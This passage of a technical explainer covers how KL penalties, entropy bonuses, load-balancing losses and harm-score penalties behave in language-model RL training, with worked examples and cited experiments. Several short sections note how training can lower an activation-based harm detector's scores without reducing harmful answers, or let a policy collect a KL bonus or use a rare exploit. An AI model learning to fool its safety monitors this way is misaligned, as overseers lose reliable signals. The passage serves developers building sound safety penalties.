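Their results with this order are good but uneven. The measure is the percentage of problems for which at least one of 16 answers is correct:

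| Model and test | No KL | KL in loss | KL subtracted after normalizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, MATH500 | 86.2 | 91.1 | 92.9 |
| 4B, AIME 2025 | 34.2 | 50.9 | 42.2 |
| 30B, MATH500 | 91.6 | 90.2 | 96.1 |
| 30B, AIME 2025 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 45.2 |

The 30B model gained a great deal from the corrected formula. The 4B model, however, did better on AIME, a hard math competition, with the ordinary KL loss, so a more faithful gradient didn't guarantee a better score.

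### Caps on the KL value

Some code caps the KL estimate to prevent numerical overflow. In 2025, verl's k3 function capped each token's value at 10. When the estimate is in the reward, the cap only limits the deduction, but in the loss it makes the estimate's derivative zero for any token beyond the cap.

k3 reaches 10 when the policy makes a token about 14 times less likely than the reference does, or about 60,000 times more likely. Suppose the reference begins a refusal with a certain token half the time, and the policy now does so 3% of the time. That token is about 17 times less likely than before. When the policy does produce it, the penalty no longer pulls its probability back up. Just below the cap, the coefficient on the score function was about −12.6, nearly the strongest pull the penalty could exert. On the other side, if the reference uses a token once in a million times, the penalty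 on that token stops working once the policy uses it more than about 6% of the time.

The cap protects training from k3's explosive gradients, so removing it could make a run less stable. verl's k3+ option avoids this conflict because it takes its gradient from k2, so capping the k3 value changes only the logged value.

### Gradient clipping and Adam

Finally, after computing the gradient, most training programs shrink the whole gradient if its length exceeds a limit, often 1. This preserves the balance between reward and penalty within a batch, but it gives less weight to batches with large gradients. A penalty that acts mainly through rare samples with large gradients therefore loses most of its effect.

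In the two-answer example with π at 0.99 and 0.01, assume the program updates after every answer, using only the penalty at β = 1. Before clipping, the average gradient is 0.490 for k3 in the loss and 0.045 for k2, an elevenfold difference. Clipping at 1 reduces the size of the rare answer B's gradient from 48.5 for k3 and 3.9 for k2 to 1, and the averages fall to 0.015 and 0.017, which are nearly equal. Larger batches and smaller β trigger clipping less often, so the effect is usually milder, but it could help explain why runs with different penalties sometimes look alike.

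Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each parameter's average gradient by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. If the penalty adds a steady 0.01 to the gradients of two parameters, and those gradients have typical sizes of 1 and 0.1, the penalty moves the second parameter ten times as far. Noise in the reward therefore weakens the penalty's effect on some parameters more than on others. Using k1 in the loss also adds noise, which increases the divisor, weakens the reward's effect and slows learning.

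Adam divides the reward and penalty gradients for a parameter by the same number, so it doesn't move the point at which the two cancel, but it does change how quickly the policy gets there. If the reward gradient disappears for long enough, as it might when the model answers every prompt correctly, the penalty alone determines the divisor. The penalty's steps then have nearly the same size for any coefficient β, much as in GRPO groups with equal rewards.

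Researchers met this problem before with weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small. Programmers used to implement it by adding the squared size of the parameters to the loss. With plain gradient descent, this shrinks every parameter by the same proportion. In 2017, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter pointed out that with Adam it shrinks parameters with large gradients less than intended. Their version, AdamW, applies the shrinkage directly to the parameters, outside Adam's division, and it became a standard optimizer for language models. A developer could separate a KL penalty from the reward in the same way, but this would take more computation than weight decay because the KL step needs its own backward pass through the model.

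## Entropy bonuses and other penalties

Penalties other than KL divergences can also have a logged value that disagrees with their gradient. This can happen whenever a penalty depends on something automatic differentiation can't pass through, such as which answer the policy sampled. The table sorts penalties by what blocks the gradient.

| Penalty | What blocks the gradient | Result of differentiating the penalty directly |
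|---|---|---|
| KL over the full vocabulary, on fixed text | Nothing | The correct gradient |
| Exact entropy at each token of the policy's own answers | The choice of earlier tokens | Correct for each token alone, but omits its effect on later entropy |
| Average of −log π over sampled answers | The choice of answer | Zero on average |
| Load balancing between parts of a network | A count of tokens | A useful substitute, by design |
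| Harm score of the written answer | The choice of answer | Exactly zero |
| Harm score from the model's internal activations | The choice of answer | Lower scores for the same answers |

### Exact and sampled entropy

At a single token, the program can compute the entropy exactly as H = −Σ π log π, and automatic differentiation gives the correct gradient. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) derives it, up to sign, for the logit of token i:

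∂H/∂(logit i) = −π_i · (log π_i + H)

In the two-answer example, where π is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, the entropy H is 0.500. Its derivative is −0.222 with respect to A's logit and +0.222 with respect to B's, so raising the entropy moves probability from A to B.

A program that can't compute the sum may average −log π over sampled answers instead. The value is right on average, but the derivative fails as it did for k1, because the score function averages to zero:

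E[∇(−log π)] = −E[∇log π] = 0

∇H = −E[log π · ∇log π]

The first line is what the program computes, and the second is the correct gradient. *Tuning Random Generators* (2025) proves the second line in work on tuning programs that generate random software tests. In the example, the logged entropy still averages 0.500, but the bonus has no effect on average.

Like k1 in the loss, the bonus can do harm once the samples are stale, because it pushes the current policy further from the older one that generated the answers. This amplifies the changes made by the last few updates. If the older policy gave A a probability of 0.7 and the current one gives it 0.8, the average gradient is +0.10, so the bonus raises A further and lowers the entropy. If the current policy gave A 0.6 instead, the bonus would lower A further.

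Stable-Baselines3, a library for training agents in games and robotics, contains this form of the bonus. When the policy's distribution has no formula for its entropy, the library's PPO code (*Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*) averages −log π over the batch, differentiates the result and logs it as `train/entropy_loss`. The bonus has a default weight of zero, so most users will never notice. If a user turns it on and trains with one environment, the default settings make ten passes over 2,048 steps in minibatches of 64, which gives 320 updates per batch, and only the first uses fresh samples. The same file handles KL safely by computing k3 with differentiation switched off and using the value only to decide when to stop updating.

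Language-model code has little need to estimate entropy from samples, since the model always provides the full distribution over the next token. The PPO function in DI-engine, which its documentation says can extend to language models, uses the exact entropy. TorchRL, PyTorch's library for reinforcement learning, estimates entropy from samples when it has no formula, using a single sample by default. Differentiating that estimate gives the correct gradient if the program draws the sample by reparameterization, but not if it treats the sample as fixed.

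RL4CO, a library for combinatorial problems, is the closest case to a language model because its policies build a solution step by step. It defines entropy over whole solutions, estimates it from the policy's own samples, and adds it to the objective without a score-function term. If the estimate is −log π of each solution, the gradient averages to zero on fresh samples. If it is a sum of exact entropies at each step, the gradient lacks only the effect of early steps on later ones. The default weight on the entropy term is again zero. None of these libraries provides an example of a language model that lost its entropy bonus this way during training, so the error is better documented in code than in trained models.

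### Entropy of a whole answer

Even an exact token-level entropy bonus can reduce the variety of whole answers. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.8 and B otherwise. After A, the next token has an entropy of 2 nats, about as much as an even choice among seven options. After B, the next token is certain. The first token's entropy is 0.500, so the entropy of the whole answer is 0.500 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.100. Raising the log-odds of A lowers the first token's entropy at a rate of 0.222, but it also makes the varied continuation more likely, which adds entropy at a rate of 0.16 × 2 = 0.32. The correct gradient is therefore +0.098, but the token-level bonus has a gradient of −0.222, which pushes the policy away from the varied continuation.

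The correct gradient needs a weight that the program treats as a constant. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, give code for a bonus that counts only correct answers. Without that restriction, it becomes:

```
seq_logp = logp.sum(-1)
weight   = (1 + seq_logp).detach()
loss     = policy_loss + beta * (weight * seq_logp).mean()
```

In the two-answer example, the weight is 0.777 for A and −0.609 for B, and the loss term's gradient averages 0.222, the correct value for minimizing negative entropy. Without `detach`, the program would differentiate both factors, which would double the average strength of the bonus.

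For long answers, the weight is large and nearly the same for every sample. A 1,000-token answer with an average log-probability of −0.3 per token has a weight of −299. The part that all samples share cancels on average but adds a lot of noise, so subtracting a baseline would make sense, as programs do with rewards.

When the bonus is restricted to correct answers, the common part no longer cancels. Fu and colleagues restrict it by multiplying the weight by 1 for a correct answer and by 0 for a wrong one. Much of the bonus then makes correct answers more likely, which the reward already does. They measured this effect by replacing the weight with a constant. For a 1.5B model, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 48.4% with ordinary GRPO, 49.2% with the constant and 50.6% with the full weight. For a 7B model, the figures were 58.9%, 59.9% and 61.1%. Between a third and a half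 of the gain therefore came from an extra push towards correct answers rather than from favouring the rarer ones. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that the gradient is exact only for fresh samples, and they split each batch of 512 into minibatches of 32, so later updates use samples that are no longer fresh.

Entropy can also be part of the reward. *GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025) raises the reward of a correct answer according to its average token entropy, relative to the rest of the group. This favours answers containing tokens the model was uncertain about, but it doesn't directly broaden the distribution at those tokens.

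### Correct bonuses with little effect

Ordinary entropy bonuses do little to improve language models' accuracy, but that isn't evidence of a wrong gradient. In the same experiments by Fu and colleagues, a standard entropy bonus raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 48.7% for the 1.5B model and from 58.9% to 59.2% for the 7B model. Both gains are smaller than the standard deviation across repeated GRPO runs, which was about 0.45 points. Token entropy did rise, so the bonus changed the policy without making its answers more accurate.

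Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence that such a bonus can have a working gradient in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with bonus weights of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002. The model's overconfidence fell steadily as the weight rose, and it was worse with the negative weight than with no bonus. If the bonus's gradient averaged to zero, overconfidence would be unlikely to change so regularly with the sign and size of the weight.

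Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, also found "weak to no gains" and attributes this to the size of the vocabulary. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, but almost all tokens are useless at any point in a text. If one token earns a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and the bonus has a weight of 0.1, the optimal policy picks the good token 99.96% of the time when there are ten tokens. With 100,000 tokens, it does so only 18% of the time, even though the gradient is correct. In a simulated problem with 100,000 actions, Shen found that the bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal but not when five or fewer were.

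Shen's remedy computes entropy over only the most likely tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one. Selecting those tokens isn't differentiable, but the gradient is exact for the set selected at each step.

The reward also changes entropy, often more than the bonus does. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, show that reinforcing an answer that is already likely enough under the policy tends to lower entropy, while discouraging such an answer tends to raise it. A fixed bonus has to counter an effect that varies throughout training, and they classify it as unable to reach a target entropy or control how entropy changes during training. Their method leaves out answers with positive advantages when entropy is too low, and answers with negative advantages when it is too high. It uses entropy only as a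 measurement, so the gradient of the entropy estimate doesn't matter.

A better-controlled bonus may still be useful. Jin and colleagues switched theirs on only when entropy fell below its level before training, and accuracy on AIME 2024 was higher than in the run without a bonus, so the poor results elsewhere may be partly due to a badly chosen weight. Fu, Shen and Li all tested the ordinary bonus against their own methods. The evidence also comes mainly from mathematics, so it is weak evidence on whether a bonus would preserve variety in open-ended conversation.

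### Load balancing and counts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses which subnetworks, or experts, process each token. Routers tend to overuse some experts, which leaves others poorly trained and slows the hardware down. Developers often add a load-balancing loss:

N · Σ f_i · P_i

Here N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens sent to expert i, and P_i is the average probability the router gives that expert. Because f_i comes from counting tokens, it changes only in jumps, and its derivative is zero almost everywhere. *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains that the gradient flows only through P_i, while f_i acts as a fixed weight.

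*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) noted that gradients can't be backpropagated through a count, and used a smooth estimate instead. *GShard* (2020) started with the quantity to be reduced, the average square of f_i, and deliberately replaced one of the two factors with P_i.

Neitemeier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts*, show why the substitution works. They start from the true objective, half the sum of (f_i − 1/N)², and replace f_i with

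P_i + stop(f_i − P_i)

This expression has the value of f_i but the derivative of P_i. The k3+ penalty also takes its value from one formula and its gradient from another. The resulting gradient is Σ (f_i − 1/N) · ∇P_i, which lowers the router's probability for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. Since the P_i always sum to one, the 1/N terms cancel, and the gradient equals that of the load-balancing loss up to a constant factor.

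The loss value, however, is a poor measure of balance. Suppose a router sends each token to the more probable of two experts and always gives expert 1 a probability of 0.6. Expert 1 gets every token, and the loss is 1.2. If training lowers the probability to 0.51, expert 1 still gets every token, but the loss falls to 1.02, close to the value of 1 for perfect balance.

The loss can even fall below 1 when the load is unbalanced. Suppose the router sends 60% of tokens to expert 1, assigning it a probability of 0.51, and the other 40% to expert 2, assigning it a probability of 0.99. The loss is then 0.92. This example contradicts the claim in *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* that uniform routing minimizes the loss, and supports *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026), which denies it. In both examples, the gradient still favours the underused expert, but the loss value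 doesn't show whether the load is balanced. Developers who want to know that should log how many tokens each expert receives.

The choice of substitute also matters. Neitemeier and colleagues replaced the normalized probability P_i with the router's raw score, and capped the gradients of both versions to keep training stable. In the worst layer of a 7.5B model, the busiest expert in a local batch received about 4.5 times its fair share of tokens with the raw score and 5.3 times with the usual loss. Model quality was similar, but they trained only one model size with one random seed.

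Some models instead balance the load by adding a bias to each expert's score and adjusting that bias according to the difference between the expert's count and the target. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) shows that this difference is the gradient of a related objective. The program can therefore use the difference as a gradient without differentiating the count.

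A better-documented problem concerns which tokens the count covers. Training software splits each batch into micro-batches, and common frameworks compute the loss within each one and then average the results. Suppose one micro-batch contains only code and another only prose, and the router sends each kind of text to its own expert with a probability of 0.9. Across both micro-batches, the load is perfectly balanced and the loss is 1. But within each micro-batch the loss is 1.8, and its gradient pushes the router to spread code and prose over both experts.

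*Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fixed this by sharing the counts across micro-batches. The probabilities don't need to be shared, because the loss is linear in P_i. The table shows the results of counting over more sequences. Lower perplexity means better prediction of text, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Model size | Sequences per count | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
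| 3.4B | 4 → 512 | 7.347 → 7.198 | 49.0% → 49.8% |
| 15B | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 | 60.0% → 60.8% |
| 43B | 8 → 128 | 5.862 → 5.779 | 55.0% → 57.3% |

To test whether the small counts did harm because they were noisy, Qiu and colleagues took equally small random samples of tokens from the whole batch. In a shorter run of the 3.4B model, perplexity was 8.041 with these samples, 8.038 with the full count and 8.167 with micro-batches. The harm therefore came from balancing each micro-batch separately, not from noise. All of these runs were pre-training, so the effect on later alignment training could differ.

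### Harm scores and thresholds

The simplest safety penalty is a score C that a classifier assigns to the finished answer. If the program subtracts C from the reward, the penalty's gradient is E[C · ∇log π], and gradient descent on the penalty makes answers with high C less likely. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives this formula for rewards in general.

If the program adds the same score to the loss, it has no effect on training:

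```
loss = policy_loss + lam * harm.mean()
```

PyTorch would raise an error if you tried to differentiate `harm` alone, as it would with a bare reward, but here `policy_loss` provides a derivative, so the program runs normally. The dashboard shows the correct harm score, but the penalty's gradient is exactly zero in every batch, so it doesn't even add noise as k1 in the loss does.

Subtracting the score from the reward is correct in principle, but GRPO's normalization can still change the penalty's strength. If the classifier flags one answer in a group of eight correct ones, that answer gets an advantage of −2.6 and the others get about +0.4, whether the deduction is 0.5 or 0.005. As with KL, normalizing the task reward before subtracting the penalty would preserve the intended weight.

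Some detectors read the model's internal activations, so their scores depend on the parameters as well as the text. Differentiating such a score directly gives only the path-wise part of the gradient, and descent on it lowers the scores of the same answers. Suppose the detector gives A 0.1 and B 0.9, and π is at 0.8 and 0.2. The average score is 0.26, and the score-function part of its gradient is −0.128, so descent on that part makes A more common. Either part can lower the logged average, so a drop in the average doesn't show that the policy writes fewer harmful answers. To make harmful answers less common, the program should treat the score as a constant and put it in the reward.

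Direct differentiation can also give the smallest gradient when the detector's score is closest to 0 or 1. Many detectors end with a sigmoid function, which turns any number into a score s between 0 and 1 and has a derivative of s(1 − s). The derivative is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but about 0.001 at 0.999. If the penalty is instead subtracted from the reward, an answer with a score of 0.999 gets almost the full deduction.

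A threshold penalty such as max(0, average harm − limit) has no gradient while harm is below the limit, so training can focus on the task there. But the penalty is computed from the batch average, which can differ from the true rate. Suppose the limit is 2%, the true rate of harmful answers is 3%, and each batch has 100 answers. About 42% of batches will contain two harmful answers or fewer and produce no penalty. With a true rate of 1%, about 8% of batches will exceed the limit and produce a penalty. The penalty is therefore weaker than intended just above the limit and sometimes active below it. Averaging the harm rate over many batches would reduce both errors.

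Jin and colleagues tested a one-sided term, an entropy bonus that they switched on and off. Its weight grew while entropy was too low and shrank otherwise, much like a Lagrange multiplier. Entropy first fell sharply, then rose and fluctuated around the threshold. This shows a one-sided term can hold a quantity near a limit, but harm is harder to measure than entropy because it may occur in only a few answers per batch. The conclusions here about harm scores are less certain than the findings about KL because they come from the formulas and small examples, not from experiments that compare the two placements in trained models.

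### KL on fixed text

A KL penalty over the full vocabulary, computed on fixed text, avoids the mismatch altogether. Suppose a developer has a set of vetted conversations, including refusals, and at each position in them computes

Σ π(v) · log(π(v)/ref(v))

over every possible next token v. Because the text is fixed and the sum is exact, automatic differentiation gives the exact gradient of the logged value for each batch, and the same is true of forward KL. The text also can't become stale, however many updates the program makes.

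Unlike the usual penalty, which limits drift on whatever the policy now writes, this one limits drift on the vetted conversations. The policy could stay close to the reference on all of them and still change its behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. The calculation also takes a lot of memory. With a vocabulary of 150,000 and four bytes per number, one model's probabilities for 1,000 tokens take up 600 megabytes.

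*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives an estimator for answers sampled from the policy. It keeps the exact sum at each position and also accounts for how the parameters change the probability of the preceding text. The estimator's gradient is correct on average for the KL of whole answers.

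## What a log can reveal and how to test a penalty's gradient

A correctly computed KL log measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy on the training prompts. It can't show whether the penalty limited that movement, because the same curve can appear without a penalty. Lambert's RLHF Book lecture on regularization includes the public log of a run that trained the open model OLMo 2 7B with GRPO for about a million episodes. The KL penalty's coefficient, β, was zero throughout the run. The reward climbs while the KL rises and then fluctuates, a pattern Lambert calls healthy.

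The KL can stay moderate without a penalty, partly because the policy learns from its own answers. Lambert cites evidence that, among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original. A low KL at the end of training is therefore weak evidence that the penalty worked.

The log is still useful as a warning. A very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model, and Verma recommends stopping a run or going back to an earlier checkpoint if the KL spikes while held-out scores fall. But a log from mathematics problems gives little information about prompts the model should refuse.

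### When the measurement misleads

A batch can miss the answers that account for most of the divergence. Suppose the reference policy uses an exploit once in a million answers, and the trained policy uses it once in a hundred. The KL is 0.082, and all of it comes from the exploit. A batch of 100 answers contains no exploit 37% of the time, and k3 then averages 0.00005. The curve would show low readings broken by spikes, and a developer who dismissed the spikes as noise would overlook the behaviour the anchor is meant to limit. Logging the largest log-ratio in each batch would make such answers easier to find.

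k3 also misses answers that the policy has nearly abandoned. In the earlier example with π at 0.99 and 0.01, where the true KL is 0.64, k3 averages only 0.19 in a batch without B, while k1 averages 0.68.

In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) found this kind of noise in a real model. They trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and estimated its KL from the original on 512 prompts, sampling 4,000 answers to each. With one answer per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, and k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The noise came from rare negative reviews that the original model would have been far more likely to write. They attribute k3's low average to numerical error. They computed k3 on whole answers, so these figures are more extreme than those in a token-by-token log would be.

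The sampling method can bias the log even with unlimited samples. The estimates assume that tokens come from the policy's full distribution, but top-k sampling picks only from the k most likely tokens. Suppose the reference gives the two most likely tokens a probability of 0.45 each, while the policy gives them 0.30 each and spreads the other 0.40 over many tokens. With k = 2, every sampled token has a log-ratio of log(0.30/0.45), or −0.41, although the true KL is at least 0.31.

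A July 2024 version of Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warned TRL users about this problem in PPO with the penalty in the reward, where a negative KL becomes a bonus. With a β of 0.05, 100 tokens like the one above would add about 2 points to the reward. Collecting this bonus may be easier for a policy to learn than the task.

A minimum answer length creates a similar loophole, because the generator ignores the end-of-answer token until the answer is long enough. A policy that puts 99% of its probability on that token leaves only 1% for all the tokens the generator can pick, so their log-ratios become very negative. The FAQ describes this backwards, with a low probability on the end token. Hugging Face recommended turning off both restrictions during training.

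Switching the log to k3 would only hide the problem, because k3 can't be negative. In the top-k example it averages 0.09 per token, which looks plausible but is less than a third of the true value.

A single k1 reading can be negative without any fault. By Schulman's figures, when the true KL is 0.005, the average of 100 samples is negative about 31% of the time. If the average stays negative over many batches, the likely causes are restricted sampling and a mismatch between the generation and training software.

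Hugging Face also advised keeping the KL between 0 and 10, but the meaning of that range depends on answer length. If the KL is summed over the answer, a value of 10 averages 0.31 per token for a 32-token answer, the limit in the FAQ's example settings, and 0.01 per token for a 1,000-token answer.

### A less noisy estimate

At each position in a sampled answer, k1 uses the log-ratio of the one token that the policy happened to pick. Amini and colleagues keep the sampled text but replace that number with the exact KL between the two next-token distributions:

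Σ_t Σ_v π(v | earlier tokens) · log(π(v | earlier tokens) / ref(v | earlier tokens))

Here t runs over the positions and v over the vocabulary. Statisticians call this Rao-Blackwellisation, which means replacing part of a random estimate with its average given what is already known. The new estimate is right on average for whole answers, and it is never negative because the term at each position is itself a KL. The model already computes the probabilities to choose a token, so this adds little arithmetic.

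In the film-review experiment, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11 with one answer per prompt, and from 0.05 to 0.03 with ten. The reduction with one answer is about the same as doubling the number of answers would give.

Amini and colleagues also state a theorem that the new estimate's variance is never higher than k1's. This is true at each position but can fail for the sum, because early tokens affect later divergences. Take the earlier example, in which π gives A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 as first tokens and the policies agree after A. Suppose that after B the policy always writes one particular token, to which the reference gives a probability of 13.5%, so the KL there is 2. For the whole answer, k1 gives 0.47 after A and 1.08 after B, while the new estimate gives 0.19 and 2.19. Both average 0.593, but the standard deviation is 0.25 for k1 and 0.80 for the new estimate.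 The proof treats the positions as independent, which drops their covariance. The measured gain is real, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it for another model.

They also trained 18 models using the matching gradient estimate and 18 using the ordinary one, with β between 0.01 and 0.1. Models trained with the matching estimate made up 76% of those with the best available trade-off between reward and KL, and 95% of those where the KL was also below 5. Both estimates are correct on average, so the advantage probably comes from lower noise.

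Amini and colleagues warn against using the exact sum in PPO's usual penalty. An exact sum computed under the older policy has already averaged over the next token using that policy's probabilities, so PPO's importance ratio no longer corrects for the choice of that token.

### Testing on a model small enough to enumerate

Even a perfect measurement of the KL doesn't test the gradient. The cheapest test that does is to run the penalty code on a model so small that a program can list every possible answer. The zeros-and-ones model that Shah and colleagues used, described earlier, is an example. It writes a one at position t with probability

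p_t = σ(a + b · c)

where σ is the sigmoid function, c is the number of ones so far, and a and b are the only parameters. The reference policy has the same form with different parameters. The exact gradient with respect to a is

E[(log π − log ref) · Σ (y_t − p_t)]

where y_t is the digit at position t. For b, each term in the sum also has a factor of c.

Across the 200 trials of 1,000 strings each, the bias is the difference between the average estimate and the exact gradient, and the variance measures the spread of the estimates.

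A version with two-digit strings is small enough to check by hand. Let a be log 4 and b be −log 4, and let the reference write both digits with equal probability. The policy starts with a one 80% of the time. Its second digit is a one with probability 0.5 after a one and 0.8 after a zero. The KL is 0.231, and the average gradients with respect to a are:

| Form of the penalty | Average gradient |
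|---|---|
| Exact reverse KL | 0.235 |
| k1 in reward | 0.235 |
| k1 in loss | 0 |
| k2 in loss, token by token | 0.266 |
| k3 in loss, token by token | 0.360 |
| k3 in reward | −0.125 |

The error in k2 comes entirely from the first digit's effect on the second, so a test with one-digit strings would miss it. The test also needs many trials. With k1 in the reward, a single trial of 1,000 strings has a typical error of 0.019, too large to distinguish 0.235 from 0.266 with confidence. Averaging 200 trials reduces the typical error to about 0.0013.

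The test should call the same function that training uses, since a fresh copy of the formula wouldn't reproduce a misplaced stop-gradient. The policy must also differ from the reference, because all these average gradients are zero when the two are equal. To test stale samples, a developer can draw the strings with slightly different values of a and b.

### Quick checks on the real model

Two further checks use the real model and need only a few backward passes. Before training starts, the policy equals the reference, so the gradient of k2 or k3 in the loss should be zero on every batch, up to rounding, while the gradient of k1 won't be. A nonzero gradient is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove there is an error, since multiplying the ratio π/[π] by an unfrozen k1 also gives a nonzero gradient.

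Later in training, a developer can substitute a different reference model with the same vocabulary and recompute the loss penalty's gradient on the same answers. If the gradient doesn't change, the penalty can't be pulling the policy toward the reference. k3 in the loss passes both checks even though its gradient follows the wrong divergence, so the checks can detect a penalty that does nothing but not one with this error.

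### Training on the penalty alone

A short run without a reward tests the optimizer as well as the gradient. The developer starts from a checkpoint that has already moved away from the reference, sets the reward to zero and checks whether the KL falls. In the simulated version by Tang and Munos, described earlier, the KL rose only when k1 was in the loss. The run can also start at the reference, where a working penalty should keep the KL near zero, while the noise from k1 in the loss should make it grow.

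A falling KL shows that the penalty pulls toward the reference, but not that it follows the gradient of reverse KL, since putting k3 in the loss also makes the KL fall. The run also doesn't measure how strong the penalty would be relative to a reward, because without a reward, Adam and GRPO's normalization can each cancel β, as described earlier.

### Comparing several values of β

To find out how much the penalty restrains a policy that is also being trained to increase reward, a developer has to train at several values of β, including zero, and compare the KL after the same number of steps. If the penalty works, the KL should fall as β rises. If β makes no difference, the penalty is either too weak or faulty. If the KL rises with β, as Open Instruct's developers saw with k1 in the loss, the penalty's gradient may be adding noise or pointing in the wrong direction.

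The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports such a sweep, in which quality ratings were best at a β of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at β = 0 and β = 2. The poor result at zero is more informative, because pure noise could lower the ratings at β = 2 but would be unlikely to improve on having no penalty. A comparison with zero can also count against the penalty. According to RLHF Book, the developers of TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

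Each value of β needs more than one run, because Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that models trained with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KLs. Testing zero and four positive values of β with three seeds each would take 15 full runs.

The comparison also fails if something else changes at the same time. Verma rescued a collapsing coding run by adding a new clipping rule and a KL penalty (β = 0.001) at once. Verma describes this as a bundle of fixes, not a controlled experiment, so the result doesn't show whether the penalty helped.

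### Controllers that adjust β

Because the final KL varied between seeds, Ziegler and colleagues let β change during some of their runs. They chose a target KL and repeatedly updated β:

e = clip((KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2)

β ← β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

β grows when the KL is above the target and shrinks when it is below, by at most 2% per update. The original PPO paper had a cruder version that doubled or halved β, according to RLHF Book. TRL once included Ziegler's controller but has since deleted it.

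A controller works only if raising β lowers the KL. Ziegler and colleagues put k1 in the reward, where a larger β does lower the KL on average. With k1 in the loss on fresh samples, a larger β adds only noise. If the KL stays more than 20% above the target, β grows by 2% at every update, reaching 7 times its starting value after 100 updates and about 20,000 times after 500. The extra noise can move the policy further from the reference, which keeps the KL high and β rising. With k3 in the reward, a larger β can push the policy away from the reference.

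The log would show β and the KL rising together, but a working penalty can also produce this pattern for a while. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO with an adaptive controller started at β = 0.05 and began to lose reward midway through training. By then the policy had moved so far that the KL term dominated the reward. A working penalty of that size should eventually bring the KL back down, but k1 in the loss would not, because its gradient averages to zero.

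A controller can often reach its target with k3 in the loss, because forward KL also pulls the policy toward the reference. The measured reverse KL would then be correct, but the policy could still differ from the one a reverse-KL penalty would produce at the same distance.

A biased log can also make the controller weaken a penalty that works. If top-k sampling makes the measured KL negative, β halves about every 34 updates, however far the policy has moved.

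### Lagrange multipliers and stand-in constraints

Constrained training treats the limit as part of the problem. The aim is to minimize g₀(θ), such as the negative reward, while keeping g(θ) at or below zero. For a KL limit, g is the KL minus its target. The standard method combines them in a Lagrangian:

L = g₀ + λ · g

Training moves the model's parameters θ to lower L and the multiplier λ to raise it, without letting λ fall below zero. The multiplier plays the role of β. The derivative of L with respect to λ is g itself, so updating the multiplier requires only a correct value, which an estimate such as k1 provides. The same estimate fails if the program differentiates it to update the model, because that update requires a correct gradient.

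Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, use this difference to enforce limits on counts. One of their examples requires at least 80% of a classifier's positive predictions to fall on members of a minority group. Like the token counts in load balancing, this count has no useful gradient. They give the model a smooth stand-in, h, that is never smaller than g, and let the multipliers follow the true constraint:

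The model minimizes λ₀ · g₀ + λ₁ · h

The multipliers maximize λ₁ · g

The weights λ₀ and λ₁ can't be negative and must sum to one. If both sides used the smooth stand-in, training would enforce a limit on it instead of on the count.

Cotter and colleagues prove that this method, which they call the proxy-Lagrangian, can produce a collection of models that nearly satisfies the true constraint on average. The collection's average objective is nearly as good as that of the best single model satisfying the stricter, smooth constraint. For m constraints, the collection needs at most m + 1 models, and the user draws one at random for each input. The guarantee applies to the collection as a whole, not to each model in it. An even mixture of a model with 1% harmful answers and one with 3% would satisfy a 2% limit, but a developer who released only the second would exceed it.

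The proof requires the model's updates to do nearly as well over the whole run as the best fixed model. For deep networks, this depends on an optimizer that comes close to the global minimum, which Cotter and colleagues call unrealistic. In practice they use ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The multipliers must meet a stricter condition, low swap regret, which means that no rule for replacing each choice with another would have done much better in hindsight. The result covers only the training data, so the model could still break the limit on new inputs.

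This theory doesn't justify using k3 in the loss as a stand-in for reverse KL, because a stand-in must never be smaller than the true quantity, and forward KL can be much smaller. For the earlier policy that uses a one-in-a-million exploit 90% of the time, forward KL is 2.3 and reverse KL is 12.1. Using k1 in the loss provides no useful stand-in. For a KL or harm limit on sampled answers, developers can more simply put the quantity in the reward, where the score function gives the correct gradient, and update the multiplier from the measured value.

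### What a training report should disclose

Readers need four pieces of information to work out which penalty a model was trained with:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Estimator | k1, k2, k3 or another formula, and whether it covers single tokens or whole answers |
| Placement | Reward or loss, with any stop-gradient, importance ratio or reward normalization |
| Sampling policy | Temperature, top-k and other restrictions, and how old the samples could be |
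| β | The fixed value, or the controller's target and the range β covered |

The report should also state whether the reference stayed frozen, and give the KL of a run with β = 0 if the developers trained one. Verma recommends recording the estimator and placement in a run manifest, a file that also lists library versions, random seeds and the rule for averaging the loss over tokens. The default averaging rule differs between libraries, so the same recipe can give different results in TRL and verl.

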